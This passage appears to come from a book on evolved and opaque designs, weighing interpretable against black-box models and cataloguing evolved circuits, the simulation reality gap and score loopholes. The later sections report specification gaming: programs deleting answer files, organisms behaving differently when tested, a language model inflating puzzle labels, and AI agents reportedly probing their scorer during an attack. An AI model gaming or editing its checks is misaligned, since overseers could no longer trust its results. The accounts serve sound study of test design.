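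Caruana's team preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct. London, by contrast, argues that the network correctly predicted who would die under existing care, and that the mistake would be to use it for a different question. He wants regulators to approve each system only for specific tasks, as they approve a drug for specific conditions. He then wants hospitals to compare the system with existing care in prospective trials and keep checking it afterwards.

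That is much stricter than accepting any system that passes a test, and it would probably catch the error. But the trial might catch it only after some patients had died. Caruana's team could catch it by reading the model, and London's reply doesn't remove this advantage.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objects to explaining opaque models after the fact as well as to using them without explanation. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) reasons that a separate explanation can't be completely faithful to a model, because if it were, it could replace the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong about one case in ten. Even an explanation that always agrees with the model might not use the same information. Age and criminal history are correlated with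 race in American arrest data, so an explanation based on race could mimic a model that never uses race.

Durán and Jongsma make a similar objection. If a second model is supposed to show how the first one works, a doctor needs a reason to believe the second model. They conclude that doctors should rely on evidence of reliability. Rudin concludes that people making high-stakes decisions should use models that need no second model to explain them, and the objection doesn't apply to those models.

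Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. It needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If people enter each one wrongly 1 per cent of the time, the share of forms with at least one mistake is

1 − 0.99^130 = 0.73

or nearly three in four. Rudin compares it with a model that predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everybody else. The two had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida.

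A program called CORELS found these rules by minimising

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ set to 0.01, the program adds a rule only if doing so reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Much like a design convention, this limit on size excludes most possible models so that people can understand the one that remains, though here it seems to have excluded nothing useful.

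COMPAS is a poor example of an opaque system, however, because experts designed it and Rudin acknowledges that it would be interpretable if its owner published it. The comparison therefore shows that courts needn't accept a trade secret. Her evidence that standard machine-learning methods also predict re-arrest no better than interpretable ones is more relevant to models that nobody understands.

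Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy an opaque model when an equally accurate interpretable one exists. A weaker version would require anyone introducing an opaque model to report how accurate the interpretable methods were. London could accept either rule, because neither makes a hospital give up accuracy. Rudin and London disagree only about cases where the opaque model is more accurate, and Rudin had not found a high-stakes application that needed an opaque model.

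### Whether interpretable models cost accuracy

For data that fits in a table with meaningful columns, such as age, income or blood pressure, a model that people can understand is often almost as accurate as one they cannot. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed set of data. Her team improved the predictions more by reading the models to find problems in the data and then correcting the data. An experiment that compares every method on the same fixed data does not measure this benefit.

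Other studies disagree about whether interpretable models are less accurate. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) summarises work by Johansson and colleagues on 16 classification tasks in drug research, where opaque combinations of models were only slightly more accurate than interpretable models. It also cites a study of real policy problems that found no direct trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. *XNNTab* (2025) reports that a neural network designed to be interpretable matched opaque methods on several data sets and did slightly worse than two of them on another. The network also beat older interpretable models on nearly every data set, which suggests that those models sacrificed some accuracy.

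Interpretable models can be harder to produce. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 tables of real data and found that the methods that explicitly keep models small took significantly longer to train. Rudin accepts that interpretable models can take more computing and expertise, but considers this worth it to avoid a flawed decision about somebody's liberty or health.

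The evidence from data in tables doesn't easily apply to images or sound. A single pixel means almost nothing, so a short list of rules about pixels won't recognise a tumour. Rudin argues that designers can build some kinds of interpretability into image models without losing accuracy, for example by having the model compare a new image with known cases. But a doctor who sees which earlier scan the model matched to the new one may still not know which features produced the match.

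A less accurate model can also lead to better decisions if people follow it more often. Suppose an opaque model is right 95 per cent of the time, but doctors distrust it and in half of all cases use their own judgement, which is right 85 per cent of the time. The combined accuracy is 90 per cent. If an understood model is right 92 per cent of the time and doctors follow it in nine cases out of ten, the combined accuracy is 91.3 per cent.

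This argument needs evidence that people use a model better when they understand it. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026), which supports interpretability research, concedes that explanations don't reliably improve people's performance. People may also trust a system too much. Véliz and colleagues suspect that transparency would partly protect against this, but they consider the effect of opaque systems on overreliance an open question.

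### Intellectual debt

Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, worries about opaque systems that work well. The Berkman Klein Center's *Intellectual Debt* (2019) quotes his definition of intellectual debt, which we take on when we accept answers without trying to find the theory behind them. Like borrowed money, the answers are useful immediately. Zittrain agrees that it would be absurd to refuse a life-saving drug because nobody knew how it worked, but he is concerned about what happens as the debts accumulate.

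One danger is that unexplained systems will affect each other. His example involves two booksellers on Amazon in 2011. Each day, one set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other set its price at 1.27059 times the first one's. Every full round therefore multiplied the prices by

0.9983 × 1.27059 = 1.268

At that rate, a $50 book would pass $1.7 million in 44 days. The lowest price for this used book about flies did reach about $1.7 million.

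The case shows that two systems can behave sensibly alone and absurdly together. Both pricing rules were simple, so it doesn't show that opacity causes such failures. But anyone who knew both rules could have predicted the result by multiplying the two numbers. With two opaque systems, an engineer would have to test them together, and the number of combinations grows quickly as systems are added. A hundred systems form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three.

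The best reply, drawn from Simon's defence of modules, is that engineers can limit the connections between systems even if they don't understand what happens inside them. A rule that no price may rise by more than 10 per cent a week would have stopped the booksellers' spiral within days, whatever had caused it. This approach works where engineers control the connections, but less well in a market, where systems that nobody deliberately connected respond to each other's prices.

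Zittrain also fears that companies will settle for answers without explanations and that research into causes will decline. He wants society to keep a record of where it relies on unexplained answers, though he doesn't propose banning their use. He also suggests that companies deposit some of their hidden data and algorithms where researchers can study them. His example of aspirin shows how long an explanation can take. He dates the drug's discovery to 1897 and the explanation to 1995, although the pharmacologist John Vane had identified its main biochemical effect in 1971.

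### A choice between two boiler controllers

Suppose a company has to choose between two controllers for 10,000 home boilers. The numbers here are invented. Engineers fully understand the first controller, which fails in 3 per cent of homes each year. The second was evolved, and nobody can explain how it works. It fails in only 1 per cent of homes each year, but there is also a 1 per cent chance each year that some unforeseen condition will stop every copy at once. The first controller has no such common fault.

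An isolated failure costs £200. If all the boilers stop together, there won't be enough engineers or spare parts, families will need hotels, and each failure will cost £1,000.

| | Understood controller | Opaque controller |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in an ordinary year | 300 | 100 |
| Chance that all fail together | 0 | 1% a year |
| Average failures per year | 300 | 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 10,000 = 199 |
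| Average cost per year | £60,000 | 0.99 × £20,000 + 0.01 × £10,000,000 = £119,800 |

The opaque controller has a third fewer failures on average but costs twice as much. Counting failures would give the wrong answer because 10,000 failures on one day do much more damage than 10,000 spread over many years. The opaque controller is cheaper only if the yearly chance of a common failure is below about 0.4 per cent.

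A supporter of the opaque controller can object that well-understood systems can also fail everywhere at once. In 2012, a routine software update at the Royal Bank of Scotland left millions of customers unable to withdraw money or make payments. If the understood controller has a 0.2 per cent chance of stopping everywhere, its average cost rises to about £79,900, and the opaque one costs more only if its own chance of stopping everywhere is above 0.6 per cent.

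The company might do better with a combination. Suppose it adds a simple thermostat to each opaque controller for £1 a year. If the controller stops, the thermostat keeps the house warm enough for the family to stay at home, so even a common failure costs only £200 per boiler. The average cost is then

199 × £200 + 10,000 × £1 = £49,800

which is lower than for either controller alone. But this assumes that the thermostat always notices the failure and doesn't share its cause. It would also be no help if the controller's failure were to produce carbon monoxide.

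### How the argument has changed

Both sides have become more critical of explanations added after the fact. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) warns that these can create an illusion of accountability while the real reasons for a decision escape scrutiny. It still calls for explanations that are true and that people can act on. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* asks researchers to test whether an explanation improves decisions, since people may be unable to use even an accurate one.

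On the other side, *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026) says that neural networks gained performance by giving up the requirement to be explainable. It accepts that no explanatory model can match the original perfectly, and argues that this must not lead to stagnation. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collect 26 cases in which AI systems surprised the people who built them, including useful discoveries and ways round the rules. They conclude that safe deployment cannot be guaranteed if a system can get round its restrictions, but they want to keep the capacity for discovery. They recommend well-defined goals, rigorous verification and human judgement, none of which requires a full explanation of the system.

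The review *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* takes a position between these two views. It finds the arguments against opaque systems that act on their own compelling, but not the arguments against all unexplained medical AI. This distinction is sensible as long as the person in charge can catch mistakes, but a doctor who has ten seconds to approve each recommendation adds little protection.

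### The facts that divide the two sides

Much of the disagreement would disappear if people knew whether systems behave in use as they do in tests. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote considers opacity in medicine a problem to the extent that it may stop a model from working in new settings or stop doctors from making good decisions with it. London's case would be much stronger if prospective trials reliably caught errors like the one about asthma, while Rudin's would be much stronger if systems often passed such trials and then failed for reasons that a reader of the model would have noticed.

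The sides also differ on whether analysts can explain a system after a search has produced it. If they usually can, a company can deploy the system first and explain it later. Sarkar, in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, expects that explanation may never catch up as models grow, but thinks this matters less than it seems because people can use models without explanations. Zittrain would see the same prediction as a reason to take on less intellectual debt.

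Finally, they disagree about how much assurance anyone can get without an explanation. The boiler company needs to know whether the yearly chance of a common failure is 1 per cent or below 0.4 per cent. A controller with a 1 per cent chance would go ten years without such a failure about 90 per cent of the time, and one with a 0.4 per cent chance about 96 per cent of the time, so such a record would hardly distinguish them. Installing more boilers would add little evidence if they all met the same conditions. An engineer who understood the controller might rule out some causes of a common failure, but would still have to show that the explanation covered the conditions in which people use the controller.

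## Whether evolved designs hold up outside their tests

The boiler company worried mainly that its opaque controller might meet a condition nobody had foreseen. This is a particular concern with evolved designs, because an evolutionary algorithm favours whatever raises the score during a test. A design can score well by relying on the temperature of the laboratory, a peculiarity of one chip or a mistake in the scoring program, all of which may be absent when a customer uses the product.

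### How a test becomes part of a design

Suppose an engineer scores three evolved circuits in a laboratory where interference from a nearby machine helps some of them. Each score is what the circuit would score without the interference, plus whatever the interference adds. The numbers are invented.

| Circuit | Points it would earn anywhere | Points from the interference | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
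| A | 60 | 5 | 65 |
| B | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| C | 55 | 10 | 65 |

The algorithm will breed mainly from B, which is the worst of the three for anyone without that machine. B's offspring inherit its dependence on the interference, and any mutation that makes better use of the interference raises the score again. If the two parts of the score vary independently and to the same extent, a winner will on average lose half its lead over the other candidates when it leaves the laboratory.

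Human engineers also test products in laboratories, but they usually know what their designs rely on. For example, an engineer who times a circuit with a quartz crystal can look up how the crystal behaves in the cold. Nobody chose what B relies on, so nobody could look it up.

An evolved design can fail in practice because it does the right job only under test conditions, or because it does a different job that earns the same score.

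### The tone circuit in the heat and the cold

While Thompson's tone circuit was evolving, the case of its chip stayed within about five degrees of 31°C. Thompson later tested the finished circuit on a range of tones at three temperatures. At 31.2°C, its output was a steady 5 volts for every tone above 4.5 kHz and a steady 0 volts for every tone below 1.6 kHz. For tones in between, it pulsed from one voltage to the other. The circuit had evolved to tell apart tones of 1.042 and 10.416 kHz, both comfortably outside that middle range.

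He heated the chip with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it by opening all the laboratory windows on a breezy evening.

| Chip temperature | Output for 1 kHz | Output for 10 kHz |
|---|---|---|
| 23.5°C | Mostly 0 volts, with brief pulses to 5 | Steady 5 volts |
| 31.2°C | Steady 0 volts | Steady 5 volts |
| 43.0°C | Steady 0 volts | Mostly 5 volts, with brief pulses to 0 |

Heating the chip moved the circuit's whole response towards higher frequencies because its timing depended on its components. The 10 kHz tone lost its steady output, so the boundary at 4.5 kHz must have risen above 10.4 kHz, more than doubling over 12 degrees. The frequency of an ordinary quartz crystal changes by less than 0.01 per cent over the same range.

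The circuit's errors at 23.5°C and 43.0°C were brief, and another circuit that averaged the output over a short time could probably have corrected them. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of stories from researchers in the field, therefore slightly overstates the problem when it says the circuit worked only in the specific temperature conditions of the laboratory. But manufacturers commonly specify chips for use between 0 and 70°C, and Thompson's results give no reason to expect the circuit to work over anything like that range.

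### Moving a design to other silicon

Thompson also loaded his final population into a different 10 by 10 region of the same chip. The best circuit from the old region scored about 7 per cent lower there, but another member of the population came within 0.1 per cent of a perfect score. After 100 more generations, which take about seven hours, the population had recovered perfect performance. The original run took more than two weeks. When he moved the new population back to the old region, its best circuit got worse, but another member worked perfectly.

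This is a reason for engineers to keep the whole population, not just the winner. Its members were genetically similar, but their small differences were enough to suit them to different pieces of silicon. However, two corners of one chip share a power supply, a temperature and a manufacturing batch, so moving to another chip is a harder test.

Whitley and colleagues ran that harder test on the Lattice chips on which they had evolved a pulse oscillator. They first tested an oscillator they had designed by hand, a chain of logic blocks that triggered one another in sequence without a clock. It ran on all four chips, at frequencies from 9.365 to 9.912 MHz. The fastest chip was 5.8 per cent faster than the slowest, although all four were the same model and were in the same room.

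The evolved oscillator did much worse. The researchers loaded it onto three other chips, and on two it produced no measurable output. On the third it ran at about 30 kHz instead of the target 1 kHz. Heating the original chip to 62°C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude, until the output fell to 0 volts. After being refrigerated at 7°C, the chip took several minutes to warm up enough for the oscillator to start. In both cases, normal behaviour returned at the normal temperature.

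The hand-made oscillator also broke the rules of digital design by having no clock, so a missing clock can't be the whole reason the evolved circuit failed to transfer. A more likely reason is that a slow signal made from very fast parts depends on small differences between them. Suppose a circuit gets its 1 kHz output from the beat between two loops, one oscillating at 10.001 MHz and the other at 10.000 MHz. If the first loop runs 1 per cent faster on another chip while the second stays the same, the beat rises from 1 kHz to 101 kHz. Such a design would turn ordinary manufacturing differences into huge errors, but Whitley and colleagues didn't find out whether their circuit worked this way.

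The comparison is limited because the hand-made oscillator did not have to meet a target frequency. An engineer asked for 1 kHz without a clock might also have produced a delicate circuit. The evolved circuit was unsteady even on the chip it evolved on.

A more successful set of evolved oscillators had a milder version of the same problem. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes circuits that Layzell evolved from ten transistors on a test board. They ran within 1 per cent of their target frequency, but swapping the transistors for nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30 per cent.

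### Evolving on many chips at once

Thompson proposed putting the variation into the test. He planned to use about ten chips from separate batches, hold them at different temperatures with electric heat pumps, and give them different supply voltages. The algorithm would load each candidate onto every chip and score it on how well it worked across them. Because the chips would run at the same time, a test would take no longer than before. According to Whitley and colleagues, he created equipment for exposing circuits to controlled conditions in this way and called it the "Evolvatron".

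The engineer has to decide how to combine ten scores into one. Suppose circuit P scores 100 on nine chips and 0 on the tenth, while circuit Q scores 88 on all of them. P has the higher average, 90 against 88, but a manufacturer would normally prefer Q because P fails on one chip in ten. If the engineer uses each circuit's worst score instead, Q gets 88 and P gets 0.

The worst score is a poor guide early in the search, however. A circuit that fails completely on one chip scores 0 even if it improves on the other nine, so selection can't favor the improvement. Thompson's threshold score had the same problem. An engineer could use the average score at first and switch to the worst score once most candidates work on all ten chips.

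Ten chips also can't cover every combination of conditions if each chip is tested at only one temperature and one voltage. With five temperatures and three voltages, there are 150 combinations of chip, temperature and voltage, and this setup tests ten of them. A circuit might work on a cold chip from one batch and a hot chip from another, yet fail on the first chip when it gets hot. Thompson acknowledged that success wasn't certain, but thought engineers could make a general solution easier to evolve than a specialised one.

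This remedy removes some of the freedom that made unconstrained evolution attractive. A circuit that has to work on every chip can't rely on a quirk found on only one chip, though it can still use unclocked feedback, intermediate voltages and any other physical effect that all the chips share. Whitley and colleagues consider it wasteful to ignore a chip's imperfections when evolution might be able to use them.

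An alternative is to let every copy be different. Whitley and colleagues cite work by Takahashi and others, who used a genetic algorithm to adjust the clock timing of chips after manufacture, so that chips with mistimed clock signals could work properly. The algorithm corrected the timing within a conventional clocked design instead of replacing that design. The engineers knew what each adjustment did, which makes this much easier than evolving a whole circuit again for each customer.

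*Temperature Tolerant Evolvable Systems Utilizing FPGA Boards and Bias-Controlled Amplifiers* describes spacecraft electronics that would keep adapting in use. Engineers normally protect spacecraft electronics with shielding, insulation and spare parts, which add weight and use power. In the proposed system, a processor monitors the circuit and, when its performance degrades, resets switches to form a new circuit. However, the processor has to keep working in the same conditions that degraded the circuit. The search also tries many bad configurations before it finds a good one, so the spacecraft would need a spare circuit unless the circuit's job could wait.

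### The reality gap

Engineers can avoid the accidents of one laboratory by scoring candidates in a simulation, but a search can exploit the simulator's errors instead.

Lehman and colleagues describe soft-bodied robots that Nick Cheney and his colleagues evolved in simulation. The simulator calculated movement in small time steps and, to save computation, used longer steps for robots with fewer cells. Evolution then produced robots with only a few cells. During one long step, a robot's lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected the collision and pushed them up. This error added energy that the robots used to vibrate quickly across the floor.

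The size of such an error can depend heavily on the length of the simulator's time step. A foot moving down at one metre per second sinks up to 1 millimetre into the ground in a time step of a thousandth of a second, and up to 10 millimetres in one ten times as long. If the simulator pushes back like a spring, the energy it gives the foot grows with the square of the depth, so the longer time step can supply 100 times as much. The researchers increased the damping on contact with the ground, set a minimum size for the robots and changed how the simulator determined its time steps.

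In 1997, Robert Feldt was evolving software to stop aircraft as they landed on an aircraft carrier. The search almost immediately produced nearly perfect scores, even for heavy bombers. Feldt found that the programs were braking so hard that the simulated force became too large for the computer to store, and the number rolled over to zero, as a car's mileage counter does after its highest reading. The simulator therefore recorded no stress on landings that would have wrecked the aircraft.

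A learned simulator can have the same weakness. Dharna and colleagues recount how Ha and Schmidhuber trained neural networks to imitate the video game Doom, then evolved a small controller inside the imitation. Some controllers moved in a way that kept the imitation's monsters from ever completing a fireball. The tactic was useless in the actual game, where a network's predictions don't control the monsters. A search like the one behind Princeton's radio chips could also find a pattern that its learned model wrongly predicts will work well, so measurements on finished chips are essential evidence.

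A circuit can also work in hardware but fail in simulation. Layzell's transistor oscillators worked on his board, but when he simulated them with all the stray capacitance he expected the board to have, they didn't oscillate. If he had been evolving circuits in that simulator, he would have discarded these.

A common way to narrow the gap between simulation and reality is to change the simulator's settings at random from test to test, so that a design can't depend on any one value. The team that evolved NASA's antenna varied its joint angles and wire thicknesses in this way. Designs may remain fragile if the variation is too small, and the search may find nothing that works if it is too large. Random settings also help only with errors in the settings. Varying the aircraft's weight and the cable's strength in Feldt's simulator would not have fixed the overflow error that turned a large enough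 force into zero.

Physical tests can catch this kind of error. If an engineer builds the five best candidates out of every 50, or loads them onto hardware, a design that scores 90 in simulation and 10 in reality will show where the simulator is wrong. These tests are cheap for a reconfigurable chip but expensive for an antenna. Carrier landings could not be tested this way, so someone would have to examine suspiciously good results by hand, as Feldt did.

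### Evolved designs that cope with change

Simulation is less risky when its results are only suggestions. Lehman and colleagues describe a six-legged robot that Antoine Cully and his colleagues prepared for damage they couldn't predict. Before the robot was damaged, Cully's team used MAP-Elites in simulation to collect a wide variety of gaits, sorted into cells by the share of time each of the six feet spent on the ground. After the robot lost the use of a leg or a motor, it tried some of these gaits physically and used the results to choose which to try next. In less than two minutes, it found a gait that worked.

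If the simulator was wrong, this robot would waste a trial or two instead of failing in use. The method also benefited from designs no engineer would have requested. The team had assumed that the cell for a robot whose feet never touched the ground would stay empty, but evolution filled it with a robot that flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. That gait might be useful to a robot with broken feet, and a designer who excluded such gaits as absurd would have removed it.

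Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved controllers on physical robots with two wheels and two light sensors. The textbook way to steer such a robot towards a light is to let each sensor drive the wheel on the opposite side. Many of the evolved robots instead spun towards the light in loops, which looks inefficient. Spinning worked at higher motor speeds, at which the textbook robot couldn't correct its course quickly enough. It also coped better with differences between individual robots and was less likely to leave them stuck in corners. It may have succeeded because many different settings produce it, whereas the textbook method needs a delicate balance between the two sides.

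The search itself can produce some robustness. Thompson notes that, under common conditions, algorithms like his tend to produce circuits that mutations are less likely to harm. His algorithm made an average of 2.7 mutations per copy across 1,800 bits. If 600 of those bits are vital, a copy has an average of 0.9 harmful mutations, and about 41 per cent of copies have none. If only 300 are vital, about 64 per cent have none. Two circuits with equal scores can therefore leave different numbers of working descendants. Thompson suggests that this may help explain why so few of his circuit's cells mattered. This tendency can also help a circuit survive some hardware faults, because a broken cell may have the same effect as a mutated one.

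These cases fit the pattern that evolved designs tend to tolerate the kinds of variation present while they evolved. Thompson's experiment included mutations in every generation but never a temperature of 43°C. Bird and Layzell write that, similarly, organisms in stable surroundings become efficient specialists, and that general solutions appear only in organisms whose surroundings vary a lot.

### The oscillator that became a radio

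Layzell wanted to evolve a transistor circuit that oscillated at exactly 25 kHz without a capacitor. Engineers normally set an oscillator's frequency with a resistor and a capacitor, and a lower frequency needs larger values. Large capacitors are difficult to make on a chip, so manufacturers usually add them separately. Programmable switches on Layzell's board could connect its ten transistors in any arrangement, and a computer could set up a new circuit in less than a millisecond.

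Transistors connected at random almost never oscillate, and preliminary experiments that rewarded only oscillation confirmed this. To get the search started, Layzell gave credit for any output, even noise. His score was

a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (25,000 − |25,000 − f|)

Here a is the strength of the output, k is a constant and f is the average frequency in hertz. f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest of 20 frequency readings taken over 2 milliseconds. A perfectly steady 25 kHz signal scores a + 25,000k. One that wanders between 18 and 22.5 kHz, averaging 20 kHz, scores a + 0.8 × 20,000k, or a + 16,000k. If the frequency is 60 Hz or less, the circuit scores only a, so that hum from the 50 Hz mains supply doesn't count as oscillation.

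Ten of the 20 runs succeeded, with outputs of at least 100 millivolts close to the target frequency. Bird and Layzell describe these as the first oscillators evolved on physical hardware that reached their target frequencies.

Some circuits scored well without oscillating properly. On an oscilloscope, their signals measured only about 10 to 50 millivolts, and the frequency changed rapidly. These circuits were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers. The signals were steady enough for the test, which lasted 2 milliseconds, or 50 cycles at 25 kHz.

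A receiver needs an aerial and an input that draws almost no current from it. The copper tracks on the circuit board served as the aerial, and an open switch with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms provided the input. Many of the circuits that failed to oscillate were so sensitive that their output voltage rose when somebody brought a hand close, stayed high while the person remained there, and fell if the person was earthed.

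Layzell had written a rule against one outside signal, the mains, but he hadn't anticipated the computers, and his formula didn't require a circuit to generate its own signal. A minimum strength of 100 millivolts would have disqualified the receivers. But imposing it from the start would also have removed the credit for weak signals, and the search needed that credit to get started. He could have added the minimum later, measured each circuit for longer or shielded the board.

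Other circuits on the board depended on different equipment in the room. Some worked only while an oscilloscope was connected, because current could reach 0 volts through it. One of these worked in simulation when Layzell replaced the oscilloscope with a 10-million-ohm resistor. Some of the successful oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench, although the laboratory had good power supplies and filters. When Layzell reloaded one of these oscillators, it worked whether or not the iron was plugged in, but only if he set the switches in the original order. He and Bird suspected that this order left an electric charge that the circuit needed to start.

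The evolved radio is usually described as a failure, which it was for someone who needed an oscillator. Bird and Layzell valued it because the board had evolved a sensor that nobody had designed, which they compare to the evolution of the middle ear bones from parts of the jaw. They argue that a simulation could hardly produce this result, because a programmer has to decide in advance which signals can affect which parts. They add that constraining the circuits would make them easier to understand but would sacrifice discoveries of this kind. Engineers who want new sensors may therefore welcome the unplanned interactions that other engineers have to test for and exclude.

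### Loopholes in the score

Evolved software can also exploit loopholes in its tests. GenProg is an evolutionary program that repairs faulty software by changing its code and keeping the versions that pass the most tests. According to Lehman and colleagues, researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried it on a program that sometimes failed to sort numbers correctly. The tests checked only whether the numbers in the output were in order, and GenProg produced a version that passed by always returning an empty list. The researchers had not required the output to contain the same numbers as the input, probably because no human programmer would need to be told.

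In another GenProg experiment, a program's score depended on how closely its output matched the correct answers stored in text files. Perfect scores suddenly appeared throughout the population, although the programs were still broken. One of them had deleted the answer files when it ran, and the scorer gave full marks if the files were missing. Better tests would have corrected the empty list, but preventing the deletions required keeping the scorer's files where the candidates couldn't change them.

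Charles Ofria's experiment shows why a separate test can be unreliable even when its measurement is accurate. He wanted to prevent small self-copying programs from evolving to copy faster, so he tested each mutant by itself and removed it if it was faster than its parent. The copying rate stayed constant for a while and then began to rise.

Ofria discovered that he was giving every mutant the same test inputs. Any program that stopped copying itself when it received those inputs passed the test, however fast it copied itself elsewhere. He changed the test to use random inputs, as in the normal environment. Programs then evolved that only sometimes, at random, performed the tasks that sped up copying. A program that performed them half the time had a 50 per cent chance of passing. He solved the problem by tracking how fast each line of programs copied itself in the normal environment and removing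 any program that would outpace its ancestors. A program could then no longer avoid removal by behaving differently in a test.

Large language models can now both write and judge candidates, which creates new loopholes. Dharna and colleagues describe ACES, a system by Pourcel and others that generates programming puzzles and uses a version of MAP-Elites to collect as many kinds as possible. One language model writes each puzzle and its solution. Another lists the skills needed to solve it, and this list determines the puzzle's cell in the archive.

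In one experiment, Pourcel and colleagues started the archive with only three puzzles. The first model began to add comments that described its puzzles as needing difficult skills, when the code was simple and unrelated to those skills. The second model copied these descriptions into its labels. Most of the archive filled up, and the system appeared to be producing a great variety of puzzles. The researchers fixed this by showing the second model only the code, without the comments. This worked because comments don't affect what a program does, so the second model didn't need them to label the puzzles.

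### How often evolved designs fail this way

Engineers cannot use either collection to estimate how often to expect such failures. Lehman and colleagues selected 32 stories from submissions by researchers who had been asked for surprising ones, and Dharna and colleagues chose theirs on a similar basis, so neither collection includes searches that worked without incident. Lehman and colleagues say that the most common surprise in digital evolution is probably a mismatch between what people meant to select and what they did select, but this does not show how common the mismatch is among all searches.

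Layzell's experiment provides one of the few counts, with 10 of his 20 runs producing proper oscillators. Bird and Layzell don't report how many of the other runs produced a radio and how many failed.

A single rate would also be misleading, because the risk depends on how many candidates the program tests. Suppose one candidate in a million exploits a flaw in the scorer. A search that tests 10,000 random candidates has a 1 per cent chance of finding such a candidate. The chance rises to 22 per cent with 250,000 tests, as in Thompson's experiment, and to nearly 100 per cent with 10 million. Selection can raise these figures, because a candidate that exploits the flaw even slightly will have more offspring.

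An experiment with the computer game NetHack supports this reasoning, although it used reinforcement learning instead of evolution. Dharna and colleagues report that Klissarov and others used a language model's judgement of progress to guide a program through the game's dungeon. The program's task was to reach the Oracle, a character several levels down. It was scored as succeeding in an unprecedented 40 per cent of attempts, but it was staying on the first level and eating a mould that causes hallucinations. Hallucinating makes monsters change appearance at random, and the scorer recorded a success whenever one next to the player looked like the Oracle. The scorer had always had this flaw, but earlier, weaker methods had never exposed it.

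Much more capable systems also examine their scorers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that the AI agents behind July's attack on the company Hugging Face seemed to be trying mainly to learn how their scorer worked.

A scorer that has been reliable for years may therefore become unreliable when engineers use it with a stronger search. They can prepare for this by keeping a second measurement that the search never uses, ideally one that works on a different principle. Layzell's oscilloscope served as such a check, and for NetHack, checking which level the player had reached would have worked. If the score keeps rising while the second measurement doesn't change, the search is probably exploiting a flaw in the scorer. If candidates were also selected on the second measurement, they could evolve to exploit its flaws as well.

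## Whether an evolved design can be understood afterwards

A second measurement may reveal that a design is exploiting the way it is scored, but it won't show what else could make the design fail. To find that out, an engineer has to work out how the design does its job, which nobody recorded while it was evolving.

Thompson and Layzell tried to work out how the evolved tone circuit worked and published their analysis in 1999. They had found that the circuit worked less well on a second chip of the same model, so it depended on something particular to the first chip's silicon.

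### Why naming the parts may not work

The tone circuit might be like a hundred weights joined at random with springs, where no single spring has a function. Nothing in the evolutionary process required each cell to have a function that an engineer could identify.

Thompson and Layzell therefore asked narrower questions that matter to the circuit's users, such as whether it might suddenly misbehave after working for months. An analyst can sometimes answer these by studying how the whole circuit changes over time, without assigning a function to each part.

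Watching the circuit in normal use reveals little about how it works, because every successful tone discriminator gives the same outputs for the same tones, whatever is inside it. The analyst has to look inside the circuit or test it under conditions outside normal use.

| Method | What it can show | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Connect an internal signal to an outside pin | What one part of the circuit is doing | The extra connection can change or stop the behaviour |
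| Apply unusual inputs, temperatures or voltages | Which conditions the circuit depends on | Doesn't show why |
| Simulate the circuit | The effect of delays and other known properties | Leaves out any physics missing from the simulator |
| Rebuild it from separate chips | Whether the original silicon matters | The new parts have different physical properties |
| Measure power use or radio emissions | When voltages inside the chip are changing | Gives only a rough idea of where |
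| Study evolutionary ancestors | The mutation that first produced the behaviour | Requires saved copies of earlier circuits |
| Compare related circuits in the population | Which features they share | Some shared features may do nothing |

### A circuit that measures time while nothing changes

Thompson and Layzell began by treating every cell as an ordinary logic gate and drawing the circuit as a logic diagram. They divided the diagram into three sections, A, B and C. Section C contains a loop that holds the output steady, while A and B contain other loops that can oscillate.

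An AND gate with one input at 0 outputs 0 whatever its other input is, so a signal can't circulate through it. When the tone goes high, a series of these gates blocks every loop in A and B, and both sections settle into a fixed state within about 20 nanoseconds.

The researchers then tested the circuit with single pulses, which had not been used during evolution. A 1 kHz square wave stays high for 500 microseconds at a time, and a 10 kHz wave for 50. One long pulse switched the output to 0 volts and one short pulse switched it to 5, so the circuit was measuring how long its input stayed high. How long the input stayed low had no effect. The output changed only after the pulse ended, and settled within 200 nanoseconds.

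It is very strange that the circuit could time the pulses. Even during the short pulse, it seemed to do nothing for 99.96 per cent of the time, yet it responded correctly as soon as the pulse was over.

Thompson and Layzell looked for hidden activity in several ways. They measured power use, which fell back to its resting level during the pulse. They also connected internal signals to an outside pin one at a time. This sometimes stopped the circuit working, but they observed at least one signal from every loop while the circuit was still telling pulses apart, and none of these signals changed during a pulse. Finally, they built a detector from two spare cells to catch internal pulses too brief to show up at the pin, and it caught none.

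Researchers simulated the circuit with many different delays and stray capacitances, but didn't reproduce its behaviour. They then rebuilt it from separate chips containing the same kind of switch that the FPGA uses to make its gates. The rebuilt version didn't work either, and it was also inactive during the pulse.

### What an ancestor revealed

The researchers went back through the evolutionary run to find the first circuit that responded to the tones. After a pulse, its output oscillated at one of two frequencies, depending on how long the pulse had lasted. The circuit's immediate predecessor always oscillated at the lower frequency. But the two circuits had identical logic diagrams, because the mutations between them had changed only details such as the source of an input that a cell ignored. A digital designer would have expected these mutations to make no difference, so the new ability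 must have come from the physics of the chip.

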